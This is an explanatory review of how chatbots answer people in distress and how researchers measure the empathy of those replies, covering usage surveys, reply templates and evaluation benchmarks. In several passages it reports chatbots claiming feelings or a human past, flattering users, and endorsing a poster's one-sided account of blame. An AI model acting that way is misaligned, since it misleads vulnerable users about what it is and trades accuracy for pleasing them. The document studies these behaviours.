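# Empathy in chatbot replies: how chatbots respond to people in distress, and how those responses are evaluated

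## What does empathy mean for a chatbot, and who asks for it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer typed messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text. People use chatbots mostly to look things up and get work done, but some also write to them when they are sad, angry, frightened or undecided. The replies are usually warm, and researchers often describe them as empathetic. The word has several meanings, however, and a study of empathy in one sense may reveal little about empathy in the others.

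### Having empathy, expressing it and being perceived as having it

Suppose someone types this to a chatbot: "My sister forgot my birthday again. She obviously doesn't care about me." The message reports an event and offers an explanation that may or may not be right. A friend who read it could empathize in three senses. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels. The friend works out that the writer is hurt, and that "again" makes this worse than a single lapse. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, so the friend is a little hurt too. Motivational empathy is wanting to help. One kind of empathy doesn't always bring the others, or useful help. A con artist may accurately read a victim's loneliness without wanting to relieve it, and a parent may be too upset by a child's distress to help much.

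Empathy can refer to the state of the person who empathizes, but expressed empathy refers to the words of a reply. "That sounds painful, especially as it isn't the first time" shows understanding even if its writer felt nothing. Perceived empathy is how empathetic a recipient or rater judges the reply to be, usually on a rating scale. According to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but rate a given text lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

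Most studies of chatbots measure expressed or perceived empathy, because researchers can collect wording and ratings. A high score is therefore evidence about the text and its readers, but very weak evidence that anything inside the model resembles concern.

This gap between a program's workings and its users' impressions has existed since the first chatbots. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, presented ELIZA, a program whose DOCTOR script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA asked whether he had. It had no model of feelings, but users began to credit it with understanding and motives even when they knew how simple it was, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of computer therapy terminals, an idea Weizenbaum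 found obscene. Weizenbaum also told a story about a secretary whom the program had taken in. His daughter Miriam later objected that the secretary badly needed an outlet for her feelings and that he had missed that need.

People disagree about whether a system without feelings can empathize. Those who think it can't usually treat affective or motivational empathy as essential. They argue that people are comforted partly because somebody else was affected and chose to give them attention, whereas a chatbot could produce a cold reply just as easily as a warm one. Those who think it can tend to define empathy by performance. A doctor seeing her twentieth patient of the day may feel very little, but few patients would call her unempathetic if she understands what they are going through and responds well. This argument is persuasive for cognitive empathy but much less so for affective and motivational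 empathy. There is also no agreed test for feelings in a language model, so the claim that it has none is an assumption, though a common one. Ratings of replies cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect the replies to sound warm.

### How a language model comes to write warmly

Developers first train a modern chatbot's model to predict the next word across a very large body of human writing, rather than giving it a script like DOCTOR. That writing includes letters, novels, advice columns and forum threads in which strangers console each other. Sympathy often follows a sentence about a forgotten birthday, so the model learns to give sympathetic continuations a high probability, whether or not it feels sympathy. It also learns contempt and bad advice from the same text.

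Training on ratings then narrows the range of replies. People compare or score candidate replies, and the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, decides what counts as an appropriate reply about suicide or self-harm by combining such feedback with data based on its own thinking about Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has drawn on outside clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with OpenAI's research, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the safety of replies from different models.

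A model can also grade replies. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of many invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026).

A chatbot's warmth depends at least partly on what its developers choose to reward in training. If raters prefer a pleasant reply to a useful one, training will pass that preference on to the model. Developers can also train a model to be less agreeable. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its 2025 models, to push back more against users, found in testing that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in a later model, Opus 4.5.

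A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, and even a very short one can change the character of a reply. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each: once with no persona, once with a two-sentence instruction to reply as a close friend, and once with a matching one to reply as a licensed therapist. Both personas made the replies more comforting. The friend persona also produced more agreement with the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist persona produced less.

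### How many people turn to chatbots for support

Surveys of adults put the share who use chatbots for emotional support at between a tenth and a third, and much of the spread seems to come from who was sampled and what counted as support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports figures at the low end. In its February 2026 survey, 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who search for information. The survey covered 5,119 adults, of whom 49% use chatbots at all, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). About one chatbot user in five therefore uses them for emotional support or advice. The share differs greatly by age, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts it at 20% for adults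 under 30 and 2% for those aged 65 and over.

The higher figures come from a broader definition, a narrower population, or both. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help from it. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Chi and colleagues cite an estimate in between, that nearly a quarter of US adults use LLMs for mental health support.

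Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is growing quickly. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes RAND's nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counseling from a professional. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives a lower figure from autumn 2025, when 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had gotten emotional support or advice from chatbots. RAND's sample also includes 18- to 21-year-olds, who use chatbots this way more than younger teens do, which helps explain the difference.

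Most of the young users in RAND's survey (63%) had told nobody about using chatbots. About 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, although the researchers warn that users may have been responding to the chatbots' flattery rather than the quality of the advice. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. In it, 39% said that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the reverse. Adults under 30 are the most likely to seek emotional support from chatbots, yet 49% of them expected more harm than help. RAND's users rated advice they had received and Pew's respondents judged effects on other people, but neither survey measured whether anyone got better.

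Emotional topics are a small part of chatbot use when developers count conversations directly. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, or more than 45 million a day. Anthropic examined roughly 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in about 6% of them, users asked for personal guidance, meaning advice on what to do in their own lives. Only 12% of those conversations concerned relationships. Guidance is a wider category than emotional support because it includes questions about careers and personal finance.

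The most serious conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the rate for suicidal planning or intent was still 0.15% then, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

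That number is uncertain. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary users would add about 900,000 false alarms, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. The detector will also miss people who never express such thoughts.

### Four kinds of situation

People who write to a chatbot in distress need different things from it. The birthday message is an example of everyday upset, where the writer mainly wants to be heard. Chi and colleagues compared posts by the same Reddit users in venting and advice-seeking communities. The venting posts contained more all-or-nothing language and more negative emotion, while the advice-seeking posts were more tentative.

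A decision made under stress is different because the reply may influence what the person does next. Someone might ask whether to stop speaking to their sister, or whether to resign tomorrow without another job. A comforting reply that only endorses the plan could harm them. Anthropic found that people asked Claude about immigration, medication doses and credit card debt, and some said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

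Ordinary kindness can affect people with ongoing mental illness differently. Reassurance calms most people, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may seek it repeatedly, and each reassurance can strengthen the compulsion. Finally, a crisis is a situation with a risk of serious harm, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse or psychosis. The priority in a crisis is to reduce the immediate danger and bring in human help, and a warm reply may do neither.

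A single message often does not reveal which situation the writer is in. The birthday message could come from someone who will forget about it by the weekend, or from someone in a depressive episode. The writer might next say that nobody would notice if they were gone. Results from tests with one message and one reply should be read with this uncertainty in mind.

### Rubrics, judges, kappa and standardized differences

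Much of the research on these replies depends on a few tools. One is the rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a rater checks a reply. For the birthday message, a simple rubric might give two points for acknowledging the hurt and one for asking what happened, and subtract three for stating as fact that the sister does not care. The reply "That hurts, and she clearly doesn't value you" would then score minus one, however kind it sounds. Chi and colleagues used a rubric with nine behaviors. The rater marks each one as present or absent, then grades the strength of those present from 1 to 4.

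An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's replies against a written rubric. Chi and colleagues gave their rubric to two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, which scored almost 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6. Few teams could pay clinicians to read that many. A judge can make systematic mistakes, so researchers compare a sample of its scores with human scores.

Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would give, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two raters sort 100 replies into "empathetic" and "not empathetic" and agree on 80. If each uses the two labels equally often, they would agree on about 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each instead labels 90 of the 100 replies empathetic, they would agree on about 82 by chance, and kappa falls slightly below zero even though they still agree on 80.

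Raw percentages can therefore make agreement look stronger than it is. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That would be a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54 if they used the two labels equally often, and lower if they used one much more than the other.

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If chatbot replies average 4.0 on a five-point empathy scale, human replies average 3.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the SMD is 0.5. A ten-point difference on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 also gives an SMD of 0.5, so reviewers can pool studies that used different scales. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because the SMD measures only the difference between the groups, it can be large even when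 both sets of replies are poor.

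## What do chatbots say to someone who is upset?

A chatbot replying to an upset user tends to first repeat the problem back, then call the feelings understandable, and then give advice, often a lot of it. Some people write this way too, but human replies vary more, and they more often include a question or a story from the writer's own life.

### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, give the most detailed description of these replies. They split each reply into phrases and labelled each phrase with at most one of ten "tactics". The examples below answer the message from the previous section: "My sister forgot my birthday again. She obviously doesn't care about me."

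| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | Gives their own reaction | "I'm so sorry." |
| Empowerment | Affirms the person's worth, effort or ability | "You deserve better." |
| Validation | Calls the feelings normal or understandable | "That makes sense." |
| Information | Offers facts or resources | "Many people forget dates without a reminder." |
| Paraphrasing | Restates the situation or feelings | "It sounds like you feel forgotten." |
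| Reappraisal | Suggests another way to see the situation | "She may just be bad with dates." |
| Self-disclosure | Mentions their own experience | "My brother forgot mine for years." |
| Advice | Suggests something to do | "You could tell her that it hurt." |
| Assistance | Offers to help personally | "I'm here if you want to talk." |
| Questioning | Asks about the feelings or situation | "What happened last year?" |

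A sentence can contain more than one tactic. In "It's understandable that you feel forgotten", the first half is validation and the second half is paraphrasing.

Gueorguieva and colleagues link the first three tactics in the table to affective empathy, the next four to cognitive empathy and the last three to motivational empathy. They added these links after settling on the tactics. The links describe the function of the words, regardless of what the writer feels.

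The researchers compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 replies from people, in two studies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and human coders labeled all the replies. In the second study, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 answered up to 1,000 posts each. The human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an LLM, labeled the replies in this study. Its labels for the first study's replies scored 0.70 against the human labels on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false labels. It scored lower on validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45), so the second study's figures for those two are less reliable.

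All six models paraphrased in at least 95% of their replies and validated in at least 89%. They gave advice in 89% to 99% of replies in the first study and 55% to 81% in the second. In the first study, the models rarely asked a question (about 1% to 11% of replies) or offered personal help (0% to 11%). They never disclosed an experience of their own, while 17% of the freelancers' replies did, as did 68% of the Reddit comments in the second study.

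In the first study, model and human replies each used a little over five different tactics on average. The models were less varied across replies because they kept using about the same five tactics.

### The template, step by step

The order of the tactics was predictable too. Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote each reply as a string of letters, such as P for paraphrasing and V for validation, and searched for patterns that fitted as many model replies as possible. The opening of their template is `X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. A question mark means that a step is optional, and a plus sign means that the tactics in the brackets can repeat in any order. The steps are:

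1. An optional emotional expression (X).
2. Paraphrasing and validation, alternating for as long as the writer likes.
3. An optional emotional expression or statement of empowerment (E).
4. Advice (A) and information (I), with paraphrasing to connect them to the person's situation.

The full template adds a block of reassurance, made up of validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal (R), and then more advice and information. This pair of blocks can occur twice, and the reply may end after any block. An invented reply to the birthday message shows how the steps fit together:

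| Part of the reply | Tactic | Step |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | Emotional expression | Opening |
| "that your sister forgot your birthday again." | Paraphrasing | Understanding |
| "It makes complete sense" | Validation | Understanding |
| "that you feel hurt and overlooked." | Paraphrasing | Understanding |
| "You deserve to be celebrated." | Empowerment | Encouragement |
| "It might help to tell her calmly how much this matters to you." | Advice | Advice |
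| "People often don't realize that a missed birthday hurts." | Information | Advice |
| "She may be forgetful and still love you." | Reappraisal | Reassurance |
| "In the meantime, you could plan something with friends." | Advice | More advice |
| "You're not alone in feeling this way." | Validation | Reassurance |

Written as letters, the reply is XPVPEAIRAV, and the template covers all of it. The chatbot validates the person's hurt without endorsing the claim that the sister doesn't care. Chi and colleagues found that a persona can shift that balance. The chatbot never asks what happened, so its advice is based on a guess about the sister.

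In the first study, the template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of the freelancers' replies. It covered 85% to 92% of the tactics in the model replies it matched. The second study is a fairer test, because the researchers had built the template from the replies in the first. In the second study, the template matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies but only 6% of the Reddit comments. It covered 81% to 91% of the tactics in the model replies it matched.

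The 6% figure probably exaggerates the contrast. The template has no place for self-disclosure, so a comment that begins "My brother did this for years" can't match it, and most of the commenters talked about themselves. Many people may also have a formula of their own, but the human sample pooled many commenters, whereas each model's replies came from a single source. The freelancers, who had studied psychology, matched the template much more often than the commenters did, although the researchers could not rule out that a few freelancers had used AI.

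The test conditions may also have encouraged the pattern. In the first study, the models had to write one "appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words, so there was little reason to ask questions that nobody would answer. Five of the six models predate 2025. Qwen3, the newest, had the lowest match rate, but a single model is not enough to establish a trend.

### More advice, less variety

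Earlier chatbots differed more from each other. For their 2025 paper *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, Chin, Baek and colleagues sent messages about depressed moods to each of eight older chatbots. ChatGPT gave informational answers in 40 of 42 replies. Replika, a companion app, expressed empathy in 28 of 36, while the mental health chatbot Woebot asked clarifying questions almost every time.

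*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, supports the finding that people now draw on a wider range of strategies than models do. Twelve people and several more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the next reply in the same conversations. An LLM then labeled the replies with 15 strategies, such as clarifying, offering hope and reframing negative thoughts. The more evenly a group uses its strategies, the smaller the gap between the most and least common ones. The gap was 60 percentage points for people, 71 for the Llama models, 76 for Gemini and 80 for both GPT and Claude. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement.

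Part of this difference may come from the instructions. They limited both models and people to one to three sentences, but told the models to acknowledge feelings and asked the people to sound natural. Twelve people with different habits would also look more balanced as a group than any one of them.

*HEART* includes 20 conversations in which the person seeking help is angry, skeptical or resistant. Human responders more often acknowledged the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations. If the birthday writer snapped, "You're only saying nice things," a human responder might answer, "You sound fed up with me," while a model would be more likely to say again that the hurt is understandable. Twenty conversations are too few to be confident about how common this is.

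Chatbot replies can be similar to one another and still each contain a lot of advice. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports that LLMs replying to people who had suffered verbal harassment suggested more coping strategies per reply than human experts or non-experts did. A larger share of the models' suggestions involved dealing with the problem, whereas non-experts mostly suggested avoiding it, for example by blocking the harasser.

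Chatbots can give advice too early. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 advised simulated caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. All four models wrote long replies, wrote more than the caregivers did, and started solving problems before exploring the situation. Acute stress reduces how much a person can take in, so crisis support usually puts listening before information.

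These conversations ran over many turns, so the models had many chances to ask questions. The one-reply format is therefore less likely to fully explain how quickly chatbots gave advice in Gueorguieva and colleagues' data. However, GPT-4.1 played the caregivers, and real caregivers might write much more or tell the chatbot to slow down.

### Talking as if they had feelings

The models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study never claimed a personal experience, but chatbots often imply one. For *That Breaks My Heart*, Oliver (2026) held the same twelve conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude in October 2025, using identical messages about invented events, including a burnt tongue, a large sum of money lost through carelessness and the disappearance of a parakeet that used to visit the family's balcony.

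In some replies, the chatbot said it felt something. Copilot answered the parakeet story with "That breaks my heart", and ChatGPT wrote that one detail "makes my heart ache a little". In response to a story about a paper cut that ruined an important document, Copilot claimed to "feel the frustration radiating off that moment". Claude answered the same story with "That's incredibly frustrating", which describes the event without claiming that Claude felt anything.

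Other replies suggested that the chatbot had a human past. Claude said of the burnt tongue, "that's the worst", which people normally say about things that have happened to them. When Oliver mentioned having done track and field at school, Claude brought up "the smell of a sun-warmed track". The chatbots also used "we" and "us" in ways that included themselves among people, as when Claude wrote that financial stress "can make us feel like we don't deserve any lightness". Gueorguieva and colleagues' coders would not count "that's the worst" as self-disclosure, because their definition requires an explicit reference to the speaker's own life, so their figure of zero excludes hints like this.

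When Oliver asked the chatbots whether they had ever felt disappointed in themselves, all four said that they do not have emotions or experiences as humans do, although ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude added that they could understand the feeling. In another conversation, however, Copilot reported heartbreak.

Oliver considers such language deceptive to an extent, but doubts that developers intend it. People expressing sympathy in English often make claims about themselves, and a model trained to sound natural and empathetic will reproduce them. But many of these phrases are conventions. Few people who hear "that's the worst" after burning their tongue think about whether the speaker has done the same, and Oliver did not test what users believed. One person wrote all the messages to draw out empathetic replies, so the examples show that chatbots talk this way, but not how often.

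### Misplaced positivity

Reassurance can backfire if it doesn't fit the situation. Gueorguieva and colleagues' coding guide lists "Everything will be okay" as an example of reappraisal. That phrase might help someone before an exam but hurt someone whose child has just died, a difference that labels for tactics don't capture.

Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, tried to measure it. They looked for three faults in supportive replies:

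- Dismissive replies brush the feeling aside ("It's only a birthday, so move on").
- Minimizing replies play it down with generic advice ("Everyone goes through this, so get some sleep").
- Unrealistic replies promise too much ("Believe in yourself and she'll never forget again").

The researchers took 379 Reddit posts about grief and stress, which they called severe concerns, and 366 milder posts asking for advice. Two trained raters compared the top-ranked human reply to each post with one from an LLM. For severe concerns, the raters found 15.4% of the LLM's replies dismissive, compared with 7.0% of the human replies. They also found that 33% of the LLM's replies minimized the concern, compared with 27% of the human ones. For milder concerns, 57% of the human replies minimized the concern, compared with 19% of the LLM's.

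This is weak evidence about the chatbots most people use. The only LLM in the comparison was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model far less capable than those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The raters also disagreed a lot about replies to the severe concerns, with a kappa of 0.28 for the LLM's replies and 0.34 for the human ones. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the shares of human replies to milder concerns that were minimizing (57%) and that had none of the three faults (64%) add up to more than 100%.

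Training chatbots on strongly emotional replies did not clearly help. Almajed and ALdayel trained two somewhat larger models on strongly emotional replies and, separately, on weakly emotional ones. The strongly emotional replies led the models to minimize people's distress more, according to automatic classifiers that were only moderately accurate.

### Does the model register what the user feels?

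A reply may sound sympathetic because the model has inferred what the user feels, or because sympathetic phrases usually follow messages like the user's. Researchers can look for evidence of such an inference by examining the numbers the model computes between receiving a message and producing its reply.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, descriptions of situations that matched ten emotions. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the emotion from the model's internal activity. The probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only which words occurred in the text reached 54.6%, so much of the signal was in the vocabulary, but the model had also encoded information about the emotion beyond that.

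The researchers then had the model reply to 200 messages from a set that includes one from a person whose wife had forgotten their birthday. While writing its replies, the model gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as the other words. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier text when it chooses the next word.

The user's emotion was weaker in the replies than in the user's messages. Bollepally and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal representation of a text matched the user's emotion, with 1 as a perfect match. The average score was 0.239 for users' messages and 0.125 for the replies, and the reply scored lower than the message in 77% of cases. The score dropped most for angry and furious users, but replies to grateful users matched the emotion slightly better than their messages did.

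A weaker match isn't necessarily a failure, since a good listener often answers fury calmly. The drop could also reflect the prompt, which told the model to act as a medical assistant and write only one or two sentences, or a trained preference for pleasant language. The measurements cannot separate these explanations. They also do not show that the model used the encoded emotion to write its reply, because the researchers never altered that encoding to see whether the reply changed. Nobody rated the quality of the replies.

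Researchers at Anthropic did make such changes in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about 171 emotions and extracted a pattern of internal activity, or vector, for each. The vectors responded to more than vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, their activity changed with the size of the dose even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Adding a vector to the model's internal activity also changed its behavior. Applying the "hostile" vector to an activity made the model less likely to choose it, while applying "blissful" made it more likely.

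Sofroniew and colleagues tried twelve emotional scenarios on Claude, including one in which a user had forgotten their mother's birthday. The "loving" vector was active just before Claude's reply in all twelve, which they regard as consistent with a tendency to reply with empathy.

Neither team claims to have found feelings in a model. Bollepally and colleagues use the term "affective empathy" to mean producing a suitable response, not sharing an emotion. Anthropic compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance whether or not the actor feels them. These experiments support a functional form of cognitive empathy, in which the model represents something about the user's state. They are not evidence that the model shares the user's emotion, because a model that has learned to predict what sad people write would need some representation of sadness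 even if it could not feel any.

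## How is the empathy of a reply measured?

To measure how empathetic a chatbot's reply to the birthday message is, a researcher could ask a stranger or the person who wrote the message, check the reply for particular behaviors, or let the conversation continue and score all of it, though each method leaves something out.

| Method | Who judges | What they score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
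| Onlooker's rating | Often a crowd worker, hired online for short tasks | How empathetic the reply seems, or which of two replies seems more so | How the recipient felt |
| Recipient's rating | The person who wrote the message | How well the reply understood or supported them | Faults the recipient doesn't notice, such as bad advice |
| Coding of behaviors | A trained rater or an LLM judge | Whether the reply contains, say, validation or a question | Whether that behavior suited this person |
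| Conversation score | The user or an LLM judge | How the exchange went over many turns | Which reply made the difference and, if the user is simulated, how a real person would react |

Researchers use separate rubrics to assess whether a reply is safe in a crisis, and clinical measures to assess whether the person's symptoms improve. The empathy measures described above don't test either.

### EPITOME and the coding of behaviors

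Sharma, Miner and colleagues published EPITOME in 2020, and researchers still use it widely to code supportive replies. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared it with three other frameworks. A rater using EPITOME reads one post and one reply, and looks for three mechanisms:

- Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern ("I'm so sorry").
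- Interpretations show an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings ("You must feel forgotten").
- Explorations try to find out more about them ("What happened last year?").

Each mechanism scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. Telling weak from strong takes judgment. One reply to a lonely forum user was, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" A crowd worker gave it the top score, but three communication experts called it a weak exploration because it left the support to the lonely person or their friends.

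EPITOME's dataset has 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, 7,062 from the support platform TalkLife and 3,081 from mental health forums on Reddit. Eight freelancers coded the pairs after up to an hour of training, and only one coded each reply. The framework has no category for advice and no negative scores, so a reply can't lose points for being pushy or wrong.

### SENSE-7 and the user's own rating

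In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked chatbot users themselves about the empathy of the replies they received. They reviewed older scales for human empathy and reduced them to seven categories that a user can observe. Each category describes how the chatbot behaves toward the user, because its motives can't be learned by asking it. The examples come from the study's participants.

| Category | What the user rates | Example |
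|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Recognizes my feelings | Poor: answered worries about several projects with seven productivity tips |
| Cognitive understanding | Recognizes my point of view and goals | Poor: gave general tips to someone who wanted a detailed fitness plan |
| Response appropriateness | Adapts to me, including when to advise | Good: acknowledged anxiety before suggesting anything |
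| Prosocial expression | Shows concern and a wish to help | Poor: told someone heartbroken about suing their sister that it couldn't help |
| Interest | Shows curiosity about my experiences | Good: asked to see a list of priorities before summarizing it |
| Contextual understanding | Considers my circumstances | Poor: gave generic suggestions to someone describing possible depression |
| Relational continuity | Remembers what I said before | Good: recalled that a user had been cutting dog walks short |

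The 109 participants worked for a large technology company. For about four weeks, each used one of four chatbots whenever they wanted help. After each conversation, they rated the empathy of every reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) or marked empathy as irrelevant. Of the 695 conversations, 30% concerned personal issues, 26% work issues and 44% information tasks such as writing. Participants thought empathy was relevant to 46% of the replies.

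Participants rated conversations 0.66 points lower overall when they had rated at least one reply as poor, after adjustment for the chatbot, the topic and the participant's characteristics. The unadjusted difference was large, at 1.14 standard deviations. Some of this may reflect the procedure, because participants rated the individual replies and the whole conversation in one sitting, and annoyance with the conversation could have affected both ratings.

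The seven categories were hard to separate in practice. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items on a scale rise and fall together, was 0.94 for the ratings of whole conversations. Users may have formed one general impression and applied it to all seven questions. Still, among the replies that users had rated on every category, 8.4% were rated poor on one and good on another. When participants ranked the categories, they most often put cognitive understanding first. Response appropriateness came second, and one participant valued it above affective understanding because "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful".

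Users rate replies partly on expectations that nobody else can see. One participant marked a chatbot down for not providing videos they had never asked for. Ratings may also depend on what users believe about the writer. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), people who suspected that AI had helped to write a supposedly human reply found it less empathetic and supportive.

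The chatbots in SENSE-7 ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so their scores are out of date. The method is still useful because few other datasets contain users' own ratings of each reply in a long conversation.

### HEART and the choice between two replies

In the *HEART* benchmark, people who were not part of a conversation choose between two replies to it. This avoids a common problem with rating scales, where one rater may give a 3 to a reply that another would give a 4.

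The researchers took 300 conversations from a collection in which crowd workers had played a person seeking help and a peer supporter. They cut each conversation off at a moment of distress or conflict. For the 20 conversations with angry or resistant seekers, they had an LLM rewrite the seeker's messages. Three people and each model then wrote the next reply. LLM judges compared the replies on five dimensions:

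- Human alignment: whether the reply sounds like a thoughtful person.
- Empathic responsiveness: whether it acknowledges and validates the feelings.
- Attunement: whether it picks up on the details of what the seeker said.
- Resonance: whether it moves the conversation forward.
- Task-following: whether it stays within its role and addresses what the seeker wants.

Fifteen human raters also chose between replies and explained their choices. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they had seen the five dimensions.

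The researchers turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength, θ, and assumes that system *i* beats system *j* with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). Systems of equal strength each win half the time, and a system that is stronger by 1 wins about 73% of the time. They then rescaled the strengths so the average was 1,500, as in chess ratings.

GPT-5 came first with 1,612 points. The human entry, which used the best of the three human replies to each conversation, scored 1,510, and Llama 3.1 70B came last among the models with 1,385. In direct comparisons between a model and a person, human raters preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and rated the rest as ties.

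Models with higher scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding tended to do better (a correlation of 0.70 across fifteen models), with some large exceptions. For example, GPT-4.1 mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much stronger on those tests. Polaris 4.0 ranked second on *HEART*, but this result deserves some caution because researchers at Hippocratic AI, which makes the model, helped create the benchmark.

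Raters never see what the seeker would have written next. A reply could win because it reads well and still end the conversation.

### EMPA and the user's state over many turns

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tries to score empathy beyond the first reply. An LLM plays the user, following a "persona card" that sets out the person's history, what they need and how readily they accept sympathy. Before the conversation, an LLM judge estimates how much this user lacks on three dimensions: being understood (cognitive), having their feelings recognized (affective), and feeling affirmed and able to act (proactive). As the tested model talks to the simulated user, the judge awards points at regular intervals for progress on each dimension and deducts points for setbacks, quoting the words that justify each decision.

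The score depends on whether a reply meets the user's main need. Suppose the birthday writer starts at (−3, −12, −4) on the three dimensions, where zero means that nothing is lacking. This person mostly needs their feelings recognized. The distance from zero is √(9 + 144 + 16) = 13, so the ideal direction of change is (3, 12, 4) / 13. EMPA multiplies the points for each reply, v, by this direction to get the reply's effect:

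ΔE = v · (3, 12, 4) / 13

A reply that only validates the hurt, and does so accurately, gets one affective point, so v = (0, 1, 0) and ΔE is 12/13, or 0.92. A reply that only affirms what the writer has done and adds a tip gets one proactive point, for a ΔE of 4/13, or 0.31. A reply that blames the writer for being upset loses five affective points, for a ΔE of −4.6. To succeed, a model must accumulate enough positive effect and either bring the user close to zero or keep moving in the right direction, so a long, pleasant conversation without progress fails.

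Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 30 scenarios, half of them with guarded users who reject generic comfort. The final score combines outcome (40%), efficiency (20%) and stability (40%), and a score of 100 roughly corresponds to making up the user's initial deficit. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 107, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 100 and GPT-5.2 Pro 98. GPT-4o, which did well in many earlier studies of single replies, scored 34. Several models in the middle of the table kept validating the user without making further progress. Seed 2.0, for example, had a better outcome score than GPT-5.2 Pro but ranked sixth because it was inefficient.

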